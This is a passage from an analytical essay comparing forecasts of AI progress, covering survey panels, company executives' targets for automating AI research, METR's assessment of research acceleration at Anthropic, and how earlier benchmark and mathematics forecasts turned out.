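| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% |

The average probabilities for rapid progress are within six percentage points of each other, and the public's is the highest. Each is again the probability that the scenario will be the best match for what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, omits this qualification when it gives the economists' 14% as the chance of the scenario "materializing".

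AI company employees are the nearest available stand-in for executives, but the table combines their answers with those of the policy researchers. The combined group consists of 27 employees and 25 policy researchers. If the policy researchers gave the same average as the economists, the employees' average was

(52 × 16.1% − 25 × 14.0%) / 27 ≈ 18%.

Even if every policy researcher had answered 0%, the employees' average would have been 52 × 16.1% / 27 ≈ 31%. Three quarters of the combined group gave rapid progress a probability of 20% or less, so at most 13 people gave more. At least 14 of the 27 employees must therefore have answered 20% or less, which puts the employees' median at or below 20%.

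The median employee gave at most a 20% chance that rapid progress would best describe 2030. Anyone who shares Amodei's January 2025 expectation, or Altman's view that AGI will probably arrive by January 2029, should give powerful AI more than a 50% chance by 2030. That difference is at least 30 percentage points, compared with a few points between the groups in the survey. The robots in the rapid scenario could explain some of it, since an executive might expect powerful AI by 2030 but not robots that can fix the plumbing anywhere. But panelists only have to choose the nearest match, and many would probably consider a world with AI that outdoes the best scientists and engineers closer to rapid than moderate progress.

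LEAP's February 2026 wave had similar results with more people. The median probability given to rapid progress was 23% among 126 industry and policy experts, 20% among economists, and 15% among both computer scientists and superforecasters. The computer scientists are the group most like the researchers in ESPAI. On the same question, the industry and policy experts were only eight points more confident than the computer scientists, which is too little to explain why executives give dates decades earlier than researchers.

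These figures are higher than those in the main study, where the median was 10% for economists and 15% for the combined group of employees and policy researchers. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have come to expect faster progress, since most of their respondents may have answered months earlier. The two surveys also recruited different people, which could explain the higher figures.

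### Why employees may differ from their chiefs

The 27 employees are a small and unusual sample. The researchers selected technical staff at random from companies that train leading models or build products with them. About 2,200 invitations went to company staff, and only 30 people completed the survey. Most of the invitations went out through a list of well-funded private AI companies, so many of the respondents may never have seen an unreleased model from a leading lab. Engineers at such labs who believed that AI would soon transform the world might also be less willing than others to spend eight hours on a questionnaire. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the industry's most extreme views about progress.

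The survey may have made the groups look more alike than they are. Respondents saw the preliminary results of the 2025 LEAP question before they answered, and in those results the average expert expected 22.3% of panelists to choose rapid progress. An employee who would otherwise have said 50% may have given a lower number, suspecting that others knew something they didn't. The survey also asked respondents to predict the verdict of a mixed panel that includes economists and policy experts. Someone who was sure that AI would reach the rapid scenario might still doubt that such a panel would recognise it.

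Employees also gave probabilities in private, while executives usually name a date in public. If Amodei's "as early as 2026" is the early end of his range and not his median, he may be much closer to Anthropic's engineers than he appears. Altman's "probably" is harder to read as the early end of a range.

But chiefs and employees probably have somewhat different expectations. The selection that 80,000 Hours described among company heads applies less to engineers, who can join for the salary or because the work is interesting. The executives' early dates may therefore reflect selection at the top of the industry more than knowledge shared across it. Asking the executives and technical staff at the same companies the survey's question would show how much of the difference is real.

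### The economy if rapid progress happens

The study separates executives' predictions about AI's economic effects from their predictions about AI itself. For each main economic outcome, respondents gave one forecast that reflected all their uncertainty about AI and three conditional forecasts, one each for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

Economists expected annual US growth of 2.5% between 2025 and 2030, or 3.3% with rapid progress. Employees and policy researchers, grouped together, expected 2.5% and 3.7%. The gap was wider for the late 2040s, when economists expected 3.5% growth after rapid progress and the other group expected 5.3%.

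The panels also forecast much lower unemployment than some executives do. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Assuming rapid progress, economists forecast 6% for 2030, one percentage point higher than without that assumption. The employees and policy researchers forecast only 8% even for 2050 under the same assumption. Many economists explained that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. An economist could therefore accept Amodei's date for powerful AI and still reject his unemployment forecast.

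Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, and much less about how fast AI will improve. They reached this conclusion by splitting up the total variance of the growth forecasts. If *Y* is growth, *R* records whether progress is rapid, and *I* is a forecaster picked at random, then

V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + V(E[*Y* | *R*]).

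Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known makes up 79% of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement between forecasters about growth in a given scenario makes up another 16%. The remaining 5% comes from not knowing which scenario will happen, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for only 0.3% of the total.

Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, despite that 0.3%. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The 0.3% is small because economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. The middle half of their probabilities for rapid progress runs from about 7% to 20%, and that 13-point difference changes the growth forecast by only about 0.13 × 1 ≈ 0.1 percentage points. The same disagreement about speed would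 matter far more if economists expected AI to have the effects Amodei describes.

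## Dates for automating the work of AI researchers

Surveyed researchers, independent forecasters and AI companies have all given dates for automating AI research. These dates are easier to compare than AGI dates because everyone means roughly the same work: thinking of ways to improve AI systems, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.

### What researchers expected for their own job

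ESPAI respondents dated the automation of four occupations, including "AI researcher", before they dated FAOL. The standard for both was that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. A system that needed a person to choose its projects would not meet this standard, and neither would one that did excellent research but cost several times a researcher's salary.

The chart of the 2023 results by Grace and colleagues shows truck driver and retail salesperson on a scale that runs to about 2035, and AI researcher on a much longer one with surgeon, HLMI and FAOL. Based on two other answers, the median year for AI researcher should fall between 2042 and 2116. Respondents gave machines even odds of producing a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, and machines that do the whole job better than people must be able to write such papers. The upper limit is the date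 for FAOL, since automating every occupation includes automating this one. The lower limit is less secure because different people answered the questions about the paper and the job. But questions about occupations tend to produce late dates, so a median before 2042 is unlikely.

Researchers' forecasts for the automation of their own job have changed more than their forecasts for most others. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by more than the 13-year shift for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but by less than the 48-year shift for full automation of labor (FAOL). AI research is also the only one of the four occupations with an earlier expected date in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey.

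### The companies' targets

OpenAI has the clearest public target. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than today's agents need.

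ESPAI's milestone is harder to reach than OpenAI's in almost every respect. OpenAI's system doesn't have to outperform human researchers, cost less than they do or work without a supervisor. It does have to exist, whereas ESPAI requires only that someone could build it. That difference should amount to a year or so at most. Machines that can do the whole job unaided can also do it with supervision, so anyone who gives a date for ESPAI's milestone should give about the same date or an earlier one for OpenAI's.

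OpenAI also decides for itself when it has reached its targets. In the same post, it announced that it had met its earlier target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). A system with this record can still meet the definition of an intern, because the definition doesn't include a success rate. If OpenAI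 judges the 2028 target as generously, it could announce an automated researcher that most of ESPAI's respondents would not recognise as one.

OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Kahn reported this as more than three days of research output for each human day. That is a stronger claim, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds an agent-workday but may produce no research output.

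Anthropic has not published a date. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026, Favaro and Clark (2026) wrote that AI able to design and develop its own successor without human help was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The accompanying timeline labels this stage "20XX?". Later statements are more definite, but they concern an easier milestone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets that threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause. People could still be doing much of the research at that point.

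### The AI Futures Project's ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a scenario called *AI 2027*, divides the automation of AI research and what follows into stages. Three of them matter here:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
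- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can do all white-collar work.

The first two definitions rest on a choice that a company would make, so AI doesn't need to be better at every part of the job. A company might still choose AI researchers with mediocre judgement about which experiments to run if they could run a hundred times as many. SAR is stricter than ESPAI's question about AI researchers because it compares AI with the best human researchers in the world, but it is also looser because it sets no limit on cost. Neither milestone entails the other, but the differences between their requirements are too small to justify dates decades apart by themselves.

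In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, assuming that companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

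These colleagues share a definition and a computer model, but their medians are 26 months apart and their 90% dates are 40 years apart, so matching the milestone evidently doesn't produce agreement even among people who work together.

Their simplest method shows where some of the difference comes from. It starts with the coding uplift *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at a constant rate. If the doubling time is *D* and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*\*, the wait is

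*t* = *D* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the uplift above 1, and a target uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Those values put the milestone 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months later, in May 2028. The starting uplift is very uncertain. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but considered this too low because people who benefit most from AI were less willing to take part. The average in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 was 4. With the other estimates unchanged, starting from 1.04 would put the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and starting from 4 would put it in September 2027.

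In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates sharply earlier. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's dates moved even more, since in August his median for the Automated Coder, an earlier stage, was January 2030.

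### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

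The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

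Including other developers' models in the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' are.

The acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is causing it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check this judgement, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential material to remove most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that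 much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Choosing a research direction, which has no clear answer, is the part of the job that companies seem furthest from automating.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions and the difficulty of estimating one's own speed-up. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

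### From a faster pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Attributing 80% of a twofold acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale gives the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

The surprise depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is right. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the lower estimate would hardly have surprised him. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the higher one, and points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before.

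A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' own work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, explains why. AI improves through growth in training compute and through better software. If software accounted for a share *s* of earlier progress, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires software progress to speed up by a factor of

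1 + 1/*s*,

which is 3 if software's share was a half and 2.5 if it was two thirds. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speed-up of labour at around 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

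Even a tenfold speed-up would not mean that AI can replace researchers. If people still do a fraction *h* of the original work at their old pace, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, so with a tenfold speed-up people could still be doing up to a tenth of the work. That tenth could include setting priorities and judging results, which OpenAI says its people still do. Optimists about SAR can reply that AI doesn't need to match people at those tasks if it makes up for weaker judgement with speed and numbers. How far speed and numbers can substitute for judgement is probably the most important disagreement about dates for SAR, and neither METR's measurement nor Cotra's calculation settles it.

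The AI Futures Project tried several ways of turning the evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
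| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can feed on itself | 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed-up, or METR overestimates the company's acceleration, several of the dates are too early. But most of the simple extrapolations ignore the further acceleration that automation would bring, so their dates are too late if the starting figures are right.

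Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though probably not ones that would change their main conclusions. They also warn that self-reported speed-ups may be too high. They call their attempt to explain why their model failed to predict METR's result highly preliminary, and they reached no strong conclusion. Their model gave recent events a chance of less than 4%, so its forecasts for the next year may also be wrong, in either direction.

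The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while a company's target has no such condition, so the two aren't directly comparable. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%, so SAR by the end of 2027 is no longer more likely than not. A slowdown is a real possibility. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

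### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, covered AI research and development, but its published highlights concern indirect signs of automation, not a date for replacing researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than that forecast. The set had only 15 problems and changes over time, so one result is weak evidence of research ability.

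The institute also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each reach a valuation of $10 billion. The median years were 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters, and the median forecaster in each group gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. A company could automate its research without dismissing anyone, so these dates could be consistent with an early SAR. But they suggest that in late 2025 the panel didn't expect AI to replace most of a technology company's staff within two years.

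An earlier pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute provides better evidence about the cause of the disagreement. In 2025, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. This meant that "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then told them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

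Superforecasters therefore seem to have doubted that AI would become so good at research more than they doubted that faster progress would follow if it did. With only 18 participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that forecasters disagreed about when AI could do a researcher's work even when they shared a definition of what would come next.

### The residual gap for one occupation

ESPAI's date for AI researchers falls between 2042 and 2116, 14 to 88 years after OpenAI's target of 2028. Much of that range reflects wording. ESPAI's definition requires machines to outperform people on quality and cost without help, while OpenAI's system can have a supervisor. Writing a high-quality machine learning paper is probably closer to OpenAI's milestone than the whole occupation is. Researchers dated that task to 2042, so the raw gap for roughly the same capability is about 14 years.

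Two more corrections make this date earlier. The first is for how the question was asked. OpenAI named a year, and ESPAI's respondents gave earlier dates when they also named years. Their wait for HLMI was then 17 years, compared with 24 when the versions of the question are combined. Reducing the 19-year wait for a machine learning paper by the same proportion gives 2037. The second correction is for the survey's age. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The table shows the dates if the wait for a paper fell by that proportion once more by October 2026, or in each of the three years.

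| Correction, each added to those above except where stated | Date for a machine learning paper | Years after OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2042 | 14 |
| Researchers name years | 2037 | 9 |
| The wait falls once more, as in 2022–23 | 2035 | 7 |
| The wait keeps falling at that pace (instead of the previous row) | 2031 | 3 |

About five of the 14 years would then come from the format of the question and another two to six from the age of the survey. The remaining three to seven years are the best estimate of the difference in belief, but the estimate is rough. It assumes that HLMI's pattern carries over to a single task, and researchers' dates for the tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. At that pace, they would have moved another two or three years earlier by October 2026, which would leave a gap of six or seven years. OpenAI's deadline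 is also a target, which may not be its median forecast. If OpenAI privately gives itself a 30% chance of meeting the deadline, the difference in belief is smaller than any of these figures.

The independent forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect SAR in 2027, before OpenAI's deadline, even though SAR is a harder milestone than a supervised automated researcher. For this occupation, the gap between them and the company is zero or slightly negative. Executives' wish to raise money and the selection of optimists to run AI companies therefore can't fully explain the early dates. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

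But these forecasters are not a random sample of outsiders, and some of their evidence comes from the companies. The AI Futures Project already expected rapid automation before METR's visit, and its new dates depend largely on Anthropic's data. Researchers who answered ESPAI in October 2023 had none of that data. The gap of three to seven years could therefore shrink if they saw it, though a researcher who doubts that benchmark scores measure research ability might still keep a much later date.

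## Forecasts whose outcomes are already known

A score on a mathematics test means much the same to a professor, a professional forecaster and a company head, so if they predict different scores, it is mostly because their beliefs about AI differ. By late 2026, the outcomes of enough such forecasts were known to compare the groups. Researchers, superforecasters and the public had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while company heads had expected somewhat faster progress.

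### Benchmarks and revenue

The table compares median forecasts, mostly from LEAP's panel, with what had happened by autumn 2026. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of sales projected over a full year.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
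|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score by end of 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score by end of 2026 | 14% | Under 23% | Under 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

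The FrontierMath forecasts were the furthest off. The best score was 19% at the time of LEAP's 2025 survey, and Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. AI passed that level more than four years early. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to the test addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A correct solution can score zero if the official answer is wrong, so the errors may have lowered earlier scores, and part of the jump to 94% may come from the corrections. The corrections can't explain the whole jump, because AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, more than Todd had expected by the end of 2026.

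LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set had only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two. The best models had each solved one at the time of the LEAP survey, and GPT-5.2 soon solved five. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight problems on a set of that size.

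On the software-task question, the groups agreed about the near future but disagreed about what follows. In April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. All three groups expected that length to at least double by the end of the year, and it did so within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when it would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

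The experts' two answers fit together only if progress slows sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means that the length doubles every

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7 months.

At that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' date is about three years later, and the public's is about ten years later. The three groups' forecasts for December 2026 differed by only half an hour, but their dates for reaching eight hours differed by nine years, although everyone had the same definition and had seen the same recent progress. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how long current trends will last.

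Todd says his forecasts were low partly because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points, but on the curve they had followed, going from 10% to 20% was no bigger a step than going from 2% to 4%.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

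### A famous unsolved problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one by 2025. Three groups had forecast when AI would solve one of these problems or another of similar rank.

| Group | What AI has to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | Solve such a problem | About 2054 |
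| LEAP experts, 2025 | Solve one or substantially help to | About 2038 |
| Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | Solve one independently, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal | 2035 |

Todd reports the 2054 date from AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 researchers. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues give probabilities of 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040, and a straight line between them crosses 50% in 2038. The third date comes from the Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters.

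AI resolved a Millennium problem in September 2026, when OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The company set 10,000 AI agents to work on it (Metz, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*), and Quanta Magazine reported that Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, had confirmed the result. In July, an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 but is not a Millennium problem (Fortune, 2026).

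Even in mathematics, the feasibility date and the recognition date can be years apart, because the forecasting questions may take years to resolve officially. LEAP's question requires a report from the Clay Institute, and if people testify that AI helped, a panel of five mathematicians has to agree that the solution probably needed it. Metaculus requires that the AI work independently and that a journal publish the proof, so a proof that people helped to guide could satisfy LEAP but not Metaculus.

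Metaculus forecasters gave the earliest date, even though their version of the milestone was the strictest. A stricter definition should make the date later, so the three-year gap between them and LEAP's experts probably understates how differently the two groups saw AI. The 16-year gap between LEAP and ESPAI is harder to interpret because LEAP surveyed its experts several months later than ESPAI and accepted substantial help from AI, and both differences should have made its date earlier.

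The ESPAI and LEAP groups gave similar chances to what happened, although ESPAI's 2054 looks like a much worse forecast than LEAP's 2038. If the yearly chance is constant, ESPAI's median of 29 years away means about 2.4% a year, or 4% over the 21 months between the survey and the Navier–Stokes result. LEAP's 20% by the end of 2030 means about 4% a year, or roughly 5% over the 14 months or so before the result. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The result is a reason to distrust all of these forecasts, since everyone considered it so unlikely, but it does little to show which group was better.

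We also can't correct the researchers' date for HLMI simply by subtracting their error. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem three years after HLMI. The mathematical milestone has now come first, and HLMI hasn't arrived, because machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers seem to have misjudged which tasks were hard as well as how fast AI would improve.

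That mistake affects the comparison with executives, whose milestones mostly leave out physical work. Researchers who have seen the 2026 results have less reason to think that intellectual work will be the last to be automated. If they now expect physical work to take longest, leaving it out would make their dates earlier by more than the 2023 answers imply.

### Company heads' predictions

Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says that someone who assumed that whatever they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

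Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months is a good test of this rule. A LEAP panelist quoted by Murphy and colleagues called the prediction "a fantastic dud", and AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. AI was certainly not writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025.

At Anthropic, though, the prediction seems to have come roughly true by June 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would account for seven eighths (88%) of the total, and more if they wrote less by hand. June 2026 was 15 months after the prediction, two and a half times the six months Amodei had allowed, which is within Todd's range. But code at an AI company is weak evidence about code elsewhere, and the LEAP panelist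 took Amodei to mean all coding in the United States, in which case the prediction may still be unfulfilled.

Executives' forecasts look much worse in the ledger than in Todd's assessment. By August 2026, the ledger listed five settled predictions about AI, four of them missed. Three of the four misses came from company heads: Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. (Musk had written only that this was "increasingly likely".) The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

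These two verdicts are compatible. The ledger consists of the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than executives' average prediction, and it counts a prediction that comes true nine months late the same as one that never does. Every prediction could miss its deadline and still come true within three times the stated wait. Musk made his in December 2024 and allowed about a year, so it would fall outside Todd's range only if it were still false in December 2027. Amodei's most important prediction, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, also has another year before its deadline.

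### Accurate forecasters with early AGI dates

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked people in a survey to predict AI's results at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed how the 421 forecasters did. Nearly three quarters had worked on AI or studied it, but four fifths of those had five years' experience or less. Half of all the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030.

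This group may not have meant the same thing by HLMI as ESPAI's respondents did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by the survey's co-organisers, describes HLMI as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, while Epoch AI understood it to include robotics. If the group used the narrower definition, the 17 years between its date and ESPAI's 2047 reflect a difference in definition as well as a difference in belief.

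Their benchmark forecasts, which have no such problem, were good.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
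| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median afterwards about 10% too high, so the two errors partly cancelled. The Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had a similar estimate of 42.4%, but it isn't independent support because the survey's community contributed the question, and only 22 people forecast on it.

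By contrast, even people who expected HLMI within about five years underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

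However, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

The AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts suggest HLMI is on track for 2030. But Epoch AI found that survey forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group's slight advantage was well within chance (*p* = 0.39). If people with early and late AGI dates predict next year's scores equally well, we can't use those scores to judge whose dates to believe.

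Two people can forecast the same benchmark scores but give different AGI dates because they disagree about how much those scores matter for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their disagreement is largely about whether high scores mean AI is close to replacing people.

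### From short forecasts to AGI dates

On matched short-term questions, the public usually expects the least progress. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 pairs of forecasts and found that the public predicted significantly less progress than experts in 71% of them. Todd says that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, although LEAP's superforecasters were slightly ahead of its experts on software tasks. Progress was faster than any of these groups expected, but a little slower than company heads expected. Executives therefore give earlier AGI dates partly because they expect faster progress, and not only because they define AGI more loosely. On recent evidence, their expectations were more accurate than those of the public or superforecasters.

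But this ranking compares answers to different questions. Panels forecast benchmark scores for fixed dates, and executives talk about code, jobs and intelligence. No company head in Todd's comparison had to forecast a FrontierMath score in 2025, so nobody knows whether Amodei or Altman would have done better than the experts on the same question.

Todd's rule is also hard to extend to AGI. Applied to the two to five years that company leaders gave in January 2025, it would put AGI between 2027 and 2040. That range includes the Metaculus median and the date researchers give for HLMI when they name years. If errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, a small error over six months becomes an error of a decade over several years, but there is no evidence yet on whether they do.

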